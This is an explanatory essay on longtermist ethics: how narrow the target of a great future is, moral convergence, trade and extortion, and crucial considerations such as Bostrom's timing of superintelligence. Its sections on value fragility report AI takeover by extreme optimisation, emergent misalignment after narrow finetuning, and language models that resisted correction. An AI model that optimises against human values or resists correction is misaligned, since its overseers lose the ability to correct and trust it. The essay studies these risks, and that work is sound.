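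They set aside two other kinds of unbounded view. A view on which value grows faster than resources would be even fussier and harder to believe. They think a view on which value grows more slowly than resources, but without limit, would share most of the problems of both bounded and unbounded views.

Bounded views, which put a ceiling on how valuable a civilisation can be, seem to make eutopia much easier to reach. Suppose a civilisation's value is *x*/(*x* + 1), where *x* is the number of star systems with a good society. A common-sense utopia around one star scores 0.5, which is already mostly great. Utopias around nine stars score 0.9, which is near-best, even if the other 10<sup>22</sup> or so reachable stars stay empty.

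But it matters what the ceiling applies to. Perhaps the most natural choice is the value of the whole universe, which probably contains a vast number of other civilisations. If they already supply 10<sup>30</sup> star systems' worth of value, humanity can only move along a short, almost flat stretch of the curve, which is practically a straight line. Nine star systems then provide only about nine parts in 10<sup>22</sup> of the value humanity could add. So despite its ceiling, the view is in practice as fussy as total utilitarianism.

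To avoid this, the ceiling would have to apply only to the difference that humanity makes, and it would have to be low. Such a view still needs a rule for counting bad things like suffering. One option is to apply the curve to the good and the bad separately, then subtract the bad from the good. Suppose a civilisation has filled all 10<sup>22</sup> stars, with one star system's worth of suffering among them. The good things score almost 1, the bad things score 0.5, and the total is just under 0.5. So, as MacAskill and Moorhouse observe, one part suffering in 10<sup>22</sup> is enough to keep the future from being mostly great. If suffering counts for more than happiness, an even smaller amount is enough.

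The alternative is to subtract the bad from the good first and apply the curve only to the result. This view really is easygoing, because even if 30 per cent of the stars held nothing but suffering, the surplus of good would be so large that the future scored almost 1. But if a million galaxies of suffering exactly cancelled out the happiness elsewhere, adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would make the whole future mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill find it strange that such a tiny change could matter so much.

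They raise two further problems for this view. Because it counts only the difference humanity makes, it can rank one option above another even when the second is at least as likely to reach any given level of total value in the universe. And if there is no limit to how bad a future can be, the view may favour extinction. For example, if the best future scores 1 and the worst scores −10,000, a 1 per cent chance of the worst outweighs a 99 per cent chance of the best.

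Fussy views have strange consequences too. If value is proportional to resources, a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is vastly better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia in our solar system. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that this seems fanatical. Their argument therefore depends on which strange consequence is hardest to accept. A reader who finds the gamble more absurd than the tipping point could reasonably prefer the easygoing view.

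The survey is also limited to views that can rank every pair of futures and that treat gambles in the standard way. This excludes, for example, the view that a civilisation of artists and one of blissful machines are not comparable. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that leaving out such views is a substantial assumption.

### When people are unsure which view is right

Most people who think about these questions are not certain of any one view. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider someone who gives equal credence to three views and scores four futures on each:

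| | Unbounded | Bounded above and below | Bounded above only |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Best feasible future** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Common-sense utopia** | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| **Extinction** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Worst feasible future** | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

The obvious approach is to average each row. This gives common-sense utopia a score of about 0.53, which makes it mostly great and seems to support the easygoing view.

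However, simple averaging treats the gap between extinction and the best future as equally important on all three views, and the choice of that gap was arbitrary. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. On the unbounded view, that discovery makes the best feasible future far better, so the score of anything on the scale of the Earth falls to less than a billionth of what it was. Averaging would then make the unbounded view almost irrelevant to ordinary choices just because the universe turned out to be big, which Moorhouse and MacAskill find absurd.

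They prefer to look for points on which the views agree. The unbounded view and the view bounded only above both put no limit on how bad suffering can be, so they plausibly agree on how bad the worst future is. If so, −1 in the first column means the same as −10,000 in the third, so everything in the first column must be multiplied by 10,000. The two bounded views plausibly agree on how good the best future is, so their columns can stay as they are.

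The rescaling can reverse a decision. Suppose a cautious policy gives a 90 per cent chance of common-sense utopia, a 5 per cent chance of the best future and a 5 per cent chance of extinction. A bold policy gives a 70 per cent chance of the best future, a 20 per cent chance of extinction and a 10 per cent chance of the worst future. With simple averages, the cautious policy scores about 0.5 and the bold one about −333. After the rescaling, the cautious policy scores about 167 and the bold one about 1,667. Under a third method, which gives each view the same overall spread of values, the two policies score nearly the same, with the cautious one slightly ahead.

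Moorhouse and MacAskill tentatively conclude that unbounded views should have the most influence on choices between futures that are all better than extinction, and that even an undecided person should therefore be somewhat fussy. They mention the possible objection that someone who knew nothing about the world might want unbounded views to have the most influence in worlds where people could create far more value than in ours, which would leave those views with little influence here. Since the methods differ on whether the bold policy is excellent or disastrous, uncertainty only weakly supports either side.

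### What is at stake in Surviving and Flourishing

The case for fussiness supports the low score that MacAskill gives to a surviving future when he compares removing all the risk of catastrophe with perfecting the future that survives. If *S* is the chance of survival and *F* is the expected value of the surviving future, with the best feasible future counted as 1, removing the risk adds (1 − *S*)*F* and perfecting the future adds *S*(1 − *F*). Dividing the gain from perfecting the future by the gain from removing the risk gives:

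*S*(1 − *F*) / ((1 − *S*)*F*)

This ratio compares complete solutions to the two problems. Raising either quantity by only one percentage point gives a smaller ratio, *S*/*F*.

| Surviving (*S*) | Flourishing (*F*) | Ratio for complete solutions | Ratio for one percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 36 | 8 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 361 | 19 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 9,801 | 99 |

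The figure of 9,801 comes from multiplying 99 by 99. Each point of Flourishing is worth 99 times as much as a point of Surviving, and there are 99 points of Flourishing left to gain for every point of risk left to remove.

The inputs are MacAskill's own judgements. He says his views are close to a chance of survival above 80 per cent and a Flourishing score below 10 per cent. He cites surveys of forecasters and AI researchers for the first number, while the second depends on philosophical arguments like those about ceilings and suffering. The Flourishing score also has a large effect on the ratio. With *S* at 0.8, the ratio falls from 36 to 4 if *F* is 0.5, and to about 0.4 if *F* is 0.9, as an easygoing person might think. In that last case, survival matters more.

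MacAskill and Philip Trammell also illustrate with numbers the idea that worlds in need of saving tend to be badly run. Suppose that our world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe and a Flourishing score of 19 per cent, or badly run, with a 38 per cent risk and a score of 1 per cent. The average risk is 20 per cent and the average score is 10 per cent. But if somebody prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, there is a 95 per cent chance that our world is the badly run one. The expected score is then 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 19 = 1.9 per cent, so the rescue is worth about a fifth of what the average score suggested.

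None of these ratios measures how much anyone could achieve. MacAskill says the strongest argument against his position concerns tractability, or how easy it is to make progress on a problem. Because of it, he doesn't confidently claim that Flourishing is the higher priority. A foundation can stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic without anyone's permission, but changing the legal status of digital beings would require governments to act, perhaps against the interests of their own citizens. An improvement would also have to last, and people dispute whether it would.

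MacAskill and Trammell guess that work on Flourishing is 10 to 100 times less tractable than work on Surviving but also 10 to 100 times more neglected, so these differences roughly cancel. They put the scale of the problem at about 100 times that of Surviving. Taken literally, these guesses would make Flourishing far more important, but MacAskill and Trammell conclude only that it is at least "in the same ballpark". Their main reason for hope is that preventing AI takeover and engineered pandemics also looked nearly impossible to work on a decade ago, and researchers have since found promising approaches and set up organisations to pursue them. But they chose these two successes in hindsight, and other fields that looked hopeless may have stayed that way.

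Even if the target is narrow, MacAskill thinks that committing to one vision of the future today would be a great mistake, and that we have almost no idea what the best feasible futures would be like. He would rather aim for "viatopia", a state of society that could guide itself towards a near-best future, whatever that turned out to be.

### Futures worse than extinction

In the product model, every factor lies between 0 and 1, so no future can score below zero. But a civilisation that spread suffering animals to other planets, or created vast numbers of miserable digital minds, could be much worse than an empty universe, and the model cannot represent this. Letting every factor be negative would not solve the problem, because multiplying two negative factors gives a positive result. One repair would be to let a single factor, such as whether lives are worth living, be negative while the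 others measure things like the size of the civilisation. A larger civilisation would then be better if its members' lives were good, and worse if they were bad.

Negative futures could also undermine the comparison between Surviving and Flourishing. If a surviving future has a 90 per cent chance of scoring 20 and a 10 per cent chance of scoring −100, its expected score is 8. If the chance of the bad outcome is 20 per cent instead, the expected score is −4, and raising the chance of survival makes the future worse in expectation. MacAskill and Trammell avoid this by assuming *F* is positive.

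In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum, Moorhouse agreed that the series does not discuss negative futures. He explained that he and MacAskill wanted to make a more focused argument about improving good futures, and did not think that bad ones were very unlikely or worth ignoring. The rest of *No Easy Eutopia* does take suffering into account, particularly in the discussion of bounded views, so the criticism applies mainly to the product model. Allowing for futures worse than extinction would hardly widen the target, but it would mean that missing it could be worse than the model allows.

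### Wonderful worlds that look barren

Measuring every future against the best feasible one can also give a wonderful world a score near zero. On a view where value is proportional to resources, a common-sense utopia around one star scores at most one part in 10<sup>22</sup>. MacAskill and Trammell count any future within 0.1 percentage points of zero as near zero. If a hundred billion happy people stayed in the solar system forever, this view would therefore put their future in the same category as extinction.

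Moorhouse raised this problem himself in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, calling it a "missing mood" in the way he and MacAskill had framed the question. He answered that a low score does not make a future hollow or neutral. Our own world, even without all its suffering, might achieve only a tiny fraction of what a great future could. A common-sense utopia would score low only because something much better was possible. Its joy, freedom and discovery would still be real, and could far exceed all the good that people have enjoyed so far.

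This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a low score means that life in such a world would be bleak. But people can still disagree about which future to hope for, because the scores come from gambles. If a world scores one part in 100,000, then a one-in-50,000 chance of the best feasible future, with extinction otherwise, is twice as good as that world for certain. Someone can agree that its inhabitants' happiness is real and still think this ranking must be wrong.

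## The view that good futures are a broad target or will be found anyway

Even if very few possible futures are excellent, people might still find one. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the essay that follows *No Easy Eutopia*, illustrates this with aeroplanes. Very few of the ways to shape a lump of metal produce a flying machine, yet aeroplanes are common because engineers looked for the shapes that fly. An optimist can argue that small errors in values do little harm, that people will come to agree on the right values, or that people who never agree can trade until nearly everyone has what they want.

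### Whether small errors in values are harmless

In each of Yudkowsky's examples, a mind completely lacks some human value, such as boredom. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, objects that this shows only what happens when part of a value system drops to zero. A face without a nose hardly looks human, but programs that learn to generate faces from photographs almost never leave out the nose, as a child drawing from memory might. She suggests that leaving out boredom is a similar mistake, made by an adult trying to write down human values from memory. Writing values down this way probably seemed closer to the plan in 2009 than it does now that machines learn from examples.

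In the earlier example of comfort, friendship and novelty, the loss is much smaller if the system gets the weights slightly wrong instead of ignoring novelty. If it divides the 100 units 40, 35 and 25, the value is 4.54, only slightly below the best possible 4.57.

Grace also doubts that human values are a single point. People would probably still differ after long reflection, and even one person might reach different conclusions depending on how the reflection went. If a machine's values fell within the human range, the future it produced would be no worse in expectation than one that some other human chose. She concedes that this could still be a huge loss by your standards, but then you would have reason to worry about other people as well as machines.

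Errors in judging futures are safe if they are small everywhere. Suppose an agent scores every possible future on a 100-point scale and is never wrong by more than one point. The future it ranks highest can be at most two points worse than the best one, because the agent can overrate the first by at most one point and underrate the second by at most one point. So fragility requires errors that are small in familiar cases and large in unfamiliar ones.

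The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *Value fragility and AI takeover*, traces the usual argument for such errors to "extremal Goodhart". Two measures that agree over a limited range of options may diverge when someone searches a much larger range for the highest score. Suppose there are a million possible futures, and an agent scores all of them correctly except for 100 very strange ones, which are worthless but get the highest scores. If the agent takes the top-scoring future, it will certainly choose a worthless one, but if it picks at random from the top-scoring tenth, the chance of that is one in a thousand.

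This weakens the comparison with faces. People judge an image generator by its typical output, and a program that searched for the most face-like image possible might produce something nobody would recognise as a face.

Carlsmith thinks that some degree of extreme optimisation is important to the fragility argument, but that nobody knows how much. The paperclip example may exaggerate the danger, because paperclips are very different from what people want. If a system tries to be helpful, harmless and honest but has slightly odd versions of those concepts, it is far less clear how hard it would have to optimise before its actions became unacceptable. He also questions whether every superintelligent agent would push its goals to the limit. It might care about several things, care only about the near future, or refuse to use certain means. It might also get 99 per cent of what it wants from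 a tiny share of resources.

A powerful agent with a little "niceness", Carlsmith's term for giving some intrinsic weight to what others want, could also prevent much of the loss. If it set aside one galaxy in a million for other people's purposes, someone who wants a pleasant planet could get nearly everything they want, though someone who wants as many happy lives as possible would get very little.

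People with similar values can also want very different futures. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* gives the example of classical utilitarians, who want the greatest balance of happiness over suffering, and negative utilitarians, who want only to minimise suffering. The two groups have similar brains and ways of thinking, and often read the same blogs. But with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would seek a universe full of bliss, while negative utilitarians would seek an empty one.

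It is less clear whether dividing power among many agents would help someone whose exact values none of them shared. Carlsmith could not find a strong reason why it would. If one agent fills its region with paperclips, another with staples and a third with thumbtacks, the result is no better for that person than paperclips everywhere. In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested that agents who must live together have reasons to reward cooperative behaviour, and that varied viewpoints guard against one mind's blind spots. He concluded that value might be "kind of fragile" rather than extremely fragile.

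Experiments on language models give weak support to both sides. In *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026), researchers instructed models to hold particular values and gave them a standard psychological questionnaire. Values that often go together in people also went together in the models' answers. But the models were following instructions, so this is better evidence that they have learned the pattern of human values than that they would act on it. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) compared models with respondents to the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll, and found that the models' values differ from human ones. The models' answers to subjective questions also wavered, yet the models resisted correction.

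Errors in training can also spread. If developers train a finished model further on a narrow set of bad examples, it may start to misbehave on unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), this happens across model families and sizes, and the reason remains in dispute. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) that the damage is broad but uneven. They could use a model's internal activity before the extra training to predict how well it would do on particular questions afterward.

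The spread counts against the hope that a narrow mistake will stay narrow. But these experiments show little about the far future. The models answered test questions, and none searched all possible futures for the one it ranked highest. Researchers can also retrain a model that turns out badly, whereas the fragility argument concerns an agent that nobody can correct. Jenner and Treutlein (2022) argue in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* that existing work already answers Grace's objections, or that the objections disappear if the case for AI risk is stated slightly differently.

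### Whether people will come to agree

Some readers of early drafts of *Convergence and Compromise* thought that even a global dictator would have a good chance of producing a mostly-great future, because he would work out what was truly valuable, come to care about it, and create it. Forethought calls the general version of this hope "WAM-convergence", for widespread, accurate and motivational. It requires most people with power to reach the right view of what makes a future good, and to want to promote the good whatever it turns out to be. Someone who wants to help the poor, but would not change course on learning that something else mattered more, lacks this motivation.

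Some historical trends are encouraging. Attitudes to slavery, civil rights, women and sexual ethics have improved over the last few centuries, by most people's standards today. The World Values Survey shows societies moving from traditional values towards secular ones and self-expression as they have industrialised and then come to depend on knowledge work. Most undemocratic governments now pretend to be democratic, which would have seemed bizarre 200 years ago.

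Forethought considers this weak evidence. People today learned their values from the same history they are judging, so they would probably have approved of wherever it had led. If Germany had won the Second World War, modern values might be much more authoritarian. Liberal values may also have spread because they suit industrial economies, and that advantage could vanish once human labour has no economic value. There has also been regress, since factory farming did not exist in 1900.

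Much past progress also depended on mistreated groups who protested and persuaded others. Humans kill about 200 million chickens a day, and chickens cannot protest or persuade anyone. Digital minds could not do so either if engineers designed them never to complain.

Present agreement may also be shallow because social pressure can produce it without much reflection. In 1890, under intense pressure from the American government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Forethought compares people today to walkers who have just set out from the same spot. After ten metres they can be at most twenty metres apart, but if two of them each walk a hundred miles at right angles, they end up 141 miles apart.

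Advanced AI could help people reflect much further and correct the factual mistakes behind many moral disputes, but it would not make them act on the results. Politicians, for example, choose advisers who broadly share their outlook. And someone might buy their partner a birthday present even if they suspect that, after countless years of ethical reflection, they would no longer think the partner deserved special treatment.

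Wealth offers a better reason for hope, because selfish wants tend to be satisfied sooner than altruistic ones. Suppose a person's satisfaction is the natural logarithm of the dollars they spend on themselves, plus a millionth of a point for every dollar they spend on others. They gain more by spending on themselves than by giving until they have spent a million dollars on themselves, and after that they give away every further dollar. With 50,000 dollars they give nothing, and with a billion they give away 99.9 per cent. People who are only faintly altruistic could therefore devote most of a very rich civilisation's resources to others.

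Billionaires do not yet behave this way. Forethought estimates that they own about 16 trillion dollars, which would earn 800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return, and that they give away about 50 billion each year, or 6 per cent of those earnings. Some selfish wants may never be satisfied, such as a wish for ever more blissful copies of oneself. People could also spend their fortunes on a mistaken ideology.

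Whether reflection would lead people to agree depends partly on whether there are moral facts to discover. Moral realists believe there are, independently of what anyone wants. If they are right, careful thinkers may well reach the same beliefs, but Forethought expects the truth to strike most people as weird or even alien, so it might not motivate them. Internalists hold that believing an act is wrong always gives a person some motive to avoid it, so people who like their lives may prefer not to learn the moral truth. Externalists hold that someone can sincerely believe an act is wrong and feel no such motive, which may be why people agree that they should give more to charity and then don't.

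If there are no moral facts, motivation is less of a problem but agreement becomes harder. Forethought focuses on subjectivism, the view that the better outcome is the one you prefer, or would prefer after some ideal process of reflection. To agree, different people would have to end up with almost the same preferences. Even two people who became classical utilitarians would have to agree on which experiences are best, out of a vast range that nobody has yet had, and on which physical structures produce them most efficiently. They would also have to make similar choices about how to reflect, such as how far to trust their first intuitions. If they had a 90 per cent chance of agreeing on each of twenty independent questions, they would agree on all of them only about 12 per cent of the time.

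The argument against convergence under anti-realism depends on good futures being a narrow target, because incomplete agreement matters little if small disagreements lose little value. Carlsmith treats convergence and the size of the target as separate questions. His best guess is that slightly different versions of one person would often reach the same values after reflection. He also would not be surprised if the futures that various other people would choose on reflection were pretty great by his own standards. He offers this as an intuition, and no one has measured how far apart such futures would be.

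Even someone who thinks convergence fairly unlikely might do best to act as if it will happen, according to a calculation by Forethought. A pessimist might instead seek power, since only their own values would produce a future they thought good. Suppose that you hold a billionth of all power, and that the future is on course for a hundred-millionth of the value it would have if you held all power. Increasing your power a hundredfold would add about a millionth of that full value. But if humans, aliens and AIs would broadly converge, the future is worth much more. If its Flourishing score is 10 per cent, raising the chance of survival by a thousandth of a percentage point would add as much, and Forethought thinks one person could do better than that over a lifetime.

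### Whether trade can replace agreement

Forethought thinks that if the target is narrow, the most likely route to a mostly-great future is exchange between people with different moral views. In a similar way, a rich collector who wants every Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar can acquire most of them with a tiny share of the world's wealth, because hardly anyone else wants them as much.

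In one hypothetical case, 99 per cent of people want a common-sense utopia close to home. On their 100-point scale, the Milky Way is worth 99.5 points, and the 20 billion other reachable galaxies together add only half a point. The remaining 1 per cent are total utilitarians who value every galaxy equally. If each group took a proportional share of every galaxy, the majority would score 99 and the minority 1. But the minority could trade its share of the Milky Way for distant galaxies.

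| | Majority's score | Minority's score |
|---|---|---|
| **No trade** | 99 | 1 |
| **Minority gets all the distant galaxies** | 99.5 | Almost 100 |
| **Minority gets half the distant galaxies** | 99.75 | About 50 |

When the minority gets all the distant galaxies, the majority gains about one point at home and loses about half a point elsewhere, so both sides benefit. A majority that bargained hard might hold out for half of those galaxies, although they would be worth only a quarter of a point to it. Even then, the minority would be about fifty times better off than without a deal. Superintelligent negotiators could make such trades easier by finding them with little effort and writing contracts that nobody could break.

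Trade achieves much less between groups that both want as many resources as possible. The same resources can sometimes satisfy both. In Grace's example, one person wants everything to be red and another wants everything to be a cube, so red cubes would suit them both. Similarly, a society could be both blissful and wise. But two religions that worship different gods, or two utilitarians who disagree about which experience is best, may have no such compromise and be able only to divide the galaxies between them.

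Forethought guesses that altruists are about ten times as common among people with roughly linear preferences as in the whole population. If one person in a thousand is an altruist, then about one in a hundred of those competing for distant galaxies would be. Even if all these altruists held the correct view, they could expect only about 1 per cent of the galaxies, and if that view is linear, the future would score about 1 out of 100. Great wealth might make this worse, because it would leave collectors of galaxies, as well as altruists, with money to spend.

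Threats can do more damage than a lack of trade. If Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, Alice can threaten to mistreat a great many of them unless he hands over resources. He has fewer resources for what he values if he gives in, and if he refuses and she carries out the threat, animals suffer only because he cared about them.

Suppose that, after the minority has bought all the distant galaxies, other groups use 1 per cent of them to carry out threats, and that one galaxy of suffering cancels out a hundred good galaxies. The minority's score falls from almost 100 to 99 − 100 = −1, which is worse than extinction. If good and bad galaxies counted equally, the score would still be 98. Forethought adds that people with the correct values may be less willing to make threats, and so could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carries out a threat. A law against threats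 is the obvious protection, but it is unclear whether every group would accept it or whether it would last. Researchers publish little on the subject, partly because learning about threats can make them more likely.

In another comment on Carlsmith's essay, Matthew Barnett was hopeful because laws and moral norms usually leave a selfish individual some freedom and a small share of the world's wealth, even though the rest of humanity could easily rob and kill them. That is enough for someone with modest wants, but a group that wants 20 billion galaxies would need much more.

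The majority could also prevent the trade by banning it. If voters prohibited settling other galaxies, or creating the digital minds that the minority hoped to create there, the majority would lose very little, but the minority would be left with almost nothing.

Trade also requires the people who hold the correct view to have something to offer. If one person in a thousand holds it and a million people share power, about a thousand of them will hold it. If only a hundred people have power, and they are a random sample, the chance that any of them holds it is about 10 per cent.

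MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, given survival, at less than 1 per cent of what it might be. Some of these arguments led him to raise his estimate closer to 10 per cent, and after analysing them in more depth he lowered it to between 5 and 10 per cent.

### What each argument needs

Small errors in an agent's values are harmless only if those values stay close to the right ones even for futures unlike anything the agent has learned from, or if no agent searches hard enough to find the futures where they go wrong. Grace's comparison with faces makes close imitation believable in ordinary cases, but nobody has yet been able to observe what an agent powerful enough to choose the whole future would do in unfamiliar ones.

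The view that people will converge on a good future requires more to go right than the view that good futures are a broad target. Something must draw very different minds towards the same values, those values must be correct, and people must care enough to act on them. All this must happen before an earlier decision fixes the outcome. Moral realism would make people more likely to agree on values but harder to motivate, and anti-realism would do the reverse.

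The argument from trade holds up best, because trade works even if most people remain selfish or mistaken. It needs a minority with roughly the right values and some power, other groups that want different things, and protection against extortion and bans. Changing laws and institutions can affect power, extortion and bans, but people cannot change whether moral realism is true. Trade still relies on a few people reaching the right values, or values close enough that the remaining error loses little value. And if the correct view is linear and has many linear rivals, its supporters may get only a few per cent of the galaxies even if nobody threatens them.

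## Crucial considerations and the risk of missing one

The arguments for surveillance, for preventing extinction and for improving the surviving future all depend on considerations that somebody happened to notice, and there may be others that nobody has noticed yet. In his talk *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, Bostrom (2014) defines a crucial consideration as one that would overturn our conclusions about where to direct our efforts if we took it into account. He compares it to a hiker's discovery that the magnet in their compass has come loose. The needle could be pointing anywhere, so the hiker's careful work on the exact direction is useless.

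Crucial considerations can follow one another, each reversing the last. Bostrom calls such a series a deliberation ladder, and his lighter example is whether to vote. The first reason to vote is that it helps the better candidate. But one vote almost never decides an election, so you could use the time better. Then again, the winner will affect millions of lives, so even a tiny chance of deciding the result is worth a trip to the polling station. But in an election that close, about half the voters prefer the wrong candidate, so either the candidates are about equally good or voters are bad at telling them apart, and in both cases there seems little reason to vote. You might be a better judge than most voters, but nearly everyone believes that about themselves.

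His other example is whether to fund nanotechnology, which would build things with molecular precision:

1. It could improve medicine and provide clean energy, so we should fund it.
2. It could also produce new weapons of mass destruction, so we should not.
3. Somebody will develop it anyway, and responsible people should get there first, so we should.
4. Responsible people are already ahead, and more money would only leave less time to prepare, so we should not.
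5. Nobody will prepare seriously until a large project begins, and a project that begins earlier will take longer, so we should start one now.
6. It would be safer to develop superintelligence first, because that could remove the dangers of nanotechnology but not the other way round, so we should oppose the funding.
7. Opposition would alienate the scientists, whom a small group could influence more easily as friends, so we should not oppose it.

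Bostrom stops there, but sees no reason to think that the arguments do.

Ordinary life seems to produce fewer of these reversals. Bostrom suggests this is because billions of people have tried to live well and learned from the results, whereas nobody has experience of steering a civilisation for billions of years. Someone who cares about the very long run can become unsure about even trivial acts. Bostrom imagines a secretary in Oxford's computer science department who sets up a mailing list to save everyone time. If the list's main effect is to hasten dangerous AI, the secretary may have made the world worse.

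### Speed or safety

Bostrom (2003) had already worked through two steps of reasoning about technological progress in *Astronomical Waste*. Stars are now burning energy that an advanced civilisation could use to support happy lives. The supercluster of galaxies around us contains about 10<sup>13</sup> stars. If each could support 10<sup>10</sup> people, every second of delay in settling them would mean the loss of more than 10<sup>13</sup> potential lives. If the inhabitants could be simulated minds running on star-powered computers, the loss would be about 10<sup>29</sup> lives per second. For a utilitarian who wants the greatest total wellbeing, speeding up technology even slightly seems to do more good than almost anything else.

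But galaxies last for billions of years, and people today could delay settlement by years or decades at most. If settlement would last a billion years, a delay of 10 million years would lose 1 per cent of its value. Raising the chance that settlement happens at all by one percentage point would gain at least as much. Bostrom therefore thinks that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years, and that these utilitarians should make reducing the risk, rather than speeding up settlement, "priority number one, two, three and four".

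This conclusion is weaker if the worlds that need saving tend to have worse futures, as in the earlier example of well-run and badly run worlds. Trammell (2018), in *Which World Gets Saved*, illustrated the problem using human violence, and allowed that a saved world might even be worse than none. Violence may keep declining until it disappears, or people may always be prone to fits of rage that lead to torture and war. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the two possibilities are equally likely, and that the future is worth 100 if peaceful and −60 if violent. An asteroid is equally likely to hit either world, so deflecting it is worth 20 on average. But if the chance of a war that ends humanity is 2 per cent in the peaceful world and 10 per cent in the violent one, someone who prevents such a war has probably saved the violent world, and the expected value of the future they have saved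 is about −33.

Trammell presents the case in which rescued worlds have negative value as an extreme one. If they are merely worse than average, Bostrom's conclusion still holds, because his margin is so wide. At a tenth of the average value, reducing risk by one percentage point would still be worth a delay of a million years. The value would have to fall to about a millionth of the average before the same reduction was worth a delay of only ten years. The priorities reverse only if rescued worlds are almost worthless or worse than nothing, and Trammell gives no evidence that they are.

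His essay also shows how easily specialists can miss a simple argument. Fifteen years after *Astronomical Waste*, Trammell raised the point with MacAskill and Toby Ord, another philosopher who works on existential risk, and both said they had not thought of it. Forethought has since added a further consideration, arguing that improving the future if humanity survives can matter as much as ensuring survival.

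### When only existing people count

Bostrom noted in 2003 that his conclusion changes on a person-affecting view, which gives no weight to creating extra happy people. On this view, extinction is bad because it cuts lives short, not because it prevents future ones. People alive now could benefit from very advanced technology only if it arrived before they died, so a utilitarian who holds this view would have to balance safety against speed.

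Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, estimates where that balance lies for one technology. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could extend this to 1,400 by keeping everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If *x* is the chance that it kills everybody, launching it immediately gives people a longer life expectancy than never launching it as long as:

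(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97 per cent. It looks like a complete reversal, but it compares launching now with never launching. When Bostrom allows for waiting while researchers make the technology safer, the answer is more cautious. Let *m*<sub>0</sub> be the annual death rate before the launch (1/40), *m*<sub>1</sub> the rate after a successful one (1/1,400), and *r* the rate at which the risk falls. His formula for the best launch date implies that people should wait until the risk has fallen to:

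(*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>) / (*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*)

If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, *r* is about 0.105 and the best time to launch is when the risk reaches 19 per cent. A risk that starts at 50 per cent takes about nine years to fall that far.

With the same rate of progress, someone who wanted to maximise the value of a billion-year future would wait about 170 years, until the risk was roughly one in a hundred million. If there were also a 0.1 per cent chance each year that something else destroyed humanity, and a successful launch would end that danger, the best wait would fall to about 38 years and the risk at launch would be about 0.9 per cent.

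Counting only existing people therefore makes the case for speed much stronger, but faster is still not always better. In many of Bostrom's more detailed models, the best plan is to develop the technology quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using it fully. He also lists many ways a pause could backfire. For example, pausing too early might make people unwilling to pause again when it matters, and enforcing a pause could require a control apparatus that leads towards totalitarianism.

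The 2026 paper and the 2003 argument use different moral standards, so the later one does not refute the earlier one either. Bostrom leaves the interests of possible future people for later work. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he wrote that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but that it might be part of a more plausible view. Some readers replied that existing people also care about what happens to humanity after they die. Others objected that the models leave out fates worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI. Including either consideration could make the best launch date later again. In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström criticised the 2026 paper for mostly favouring AI acceleration, which he considers abhorrent in present circumstances.

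### How quickly confidence disappears

Yudkowsky feared that the future could lose most of its worth if a single value were missing. Plans can be fragile in a similar way, because a policy that seems helpful can turn out to be harmful when one overlooked argument is taken into account. A civilisation with excellent values and no dangerous inventions could still overlook such an argument.

Suppose that the known arguments favour one of two opposite policies. There are *k* considerations that nobody has discovered, and each independently has a probability *q* of reversing the verdict. Two reversals cancel out, so the present verdict is right if the number of reversals is even. With two undiscovered considerations and *q* = 0.2, the chance of no reversals is 0.8 × 0.8 and the chance of two is 0.2 × 0.2, which makes 0.68 in total. The general formula is:

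(1 + (1 − 2*q*)<sup>*k*</sup>) / 2

The table shows the case where *q* = 0.2, the right policy does 100 units of good, and the wrong one does 100 units of harm.

| Undiscovered considerations | Chance that the present verdict is right | Expected value of following it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 60 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 36 |
| 5 | 0.54 | 7.8 |
| 10 | 0.503 | 0.6 |

With five considerations missing, the current judgment of the policy is barely more reliable than a coin toss. If the policy were also certain to lose 10 units of value, it would no longer be worthwhile. More research helps little at first. Finding the first of the five considerations raises the expected value from 7.8 to 13, while finding the last raises it from 60 to 100, although nobody can tell when they have found the last one.

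The calculation may be too pessimistic, since it treats every new consideration as either irrelevant or a complete reversal. Many arguments only make a case somewhat stronger or weaker. If the present case for a policy has a strength of 10, and each of five undiscovered considerations is equally likely to add or subtract 3, the verdict changes only if all five count against the policy, which has about a 3 per cent chance of happening. The shift from prioritising speed to prioritising safety was a complete reversal, because the new consideration outweighed the old one by a factor of at least hundreds of thousands. A later argument would have to be just as powerful to undo that shift.

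The considerations may also not be independent. In the voting example, most steps answer the one before, so finding one makes it likely that somebody will find the next. If all five considerations reversed the verdict together or not at all, the chance that it was right would be 0.8 rather than 0.54. Nobody knows *k*, and this uncertainty also affects the result. If *k* is equally likely to be zero or ten, its average is still five, but the chance that the verdict is right is about 0.75.

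Other mistakes in the assumptions can make the formula overstate the chance of being right. If just one undiscovered consideration is as likely as not to reverse the verdict, that chance is exactly one-half, however unlikely the others are to reverse it. The formula also assumes that people have correctly weighed the arguments they already know.

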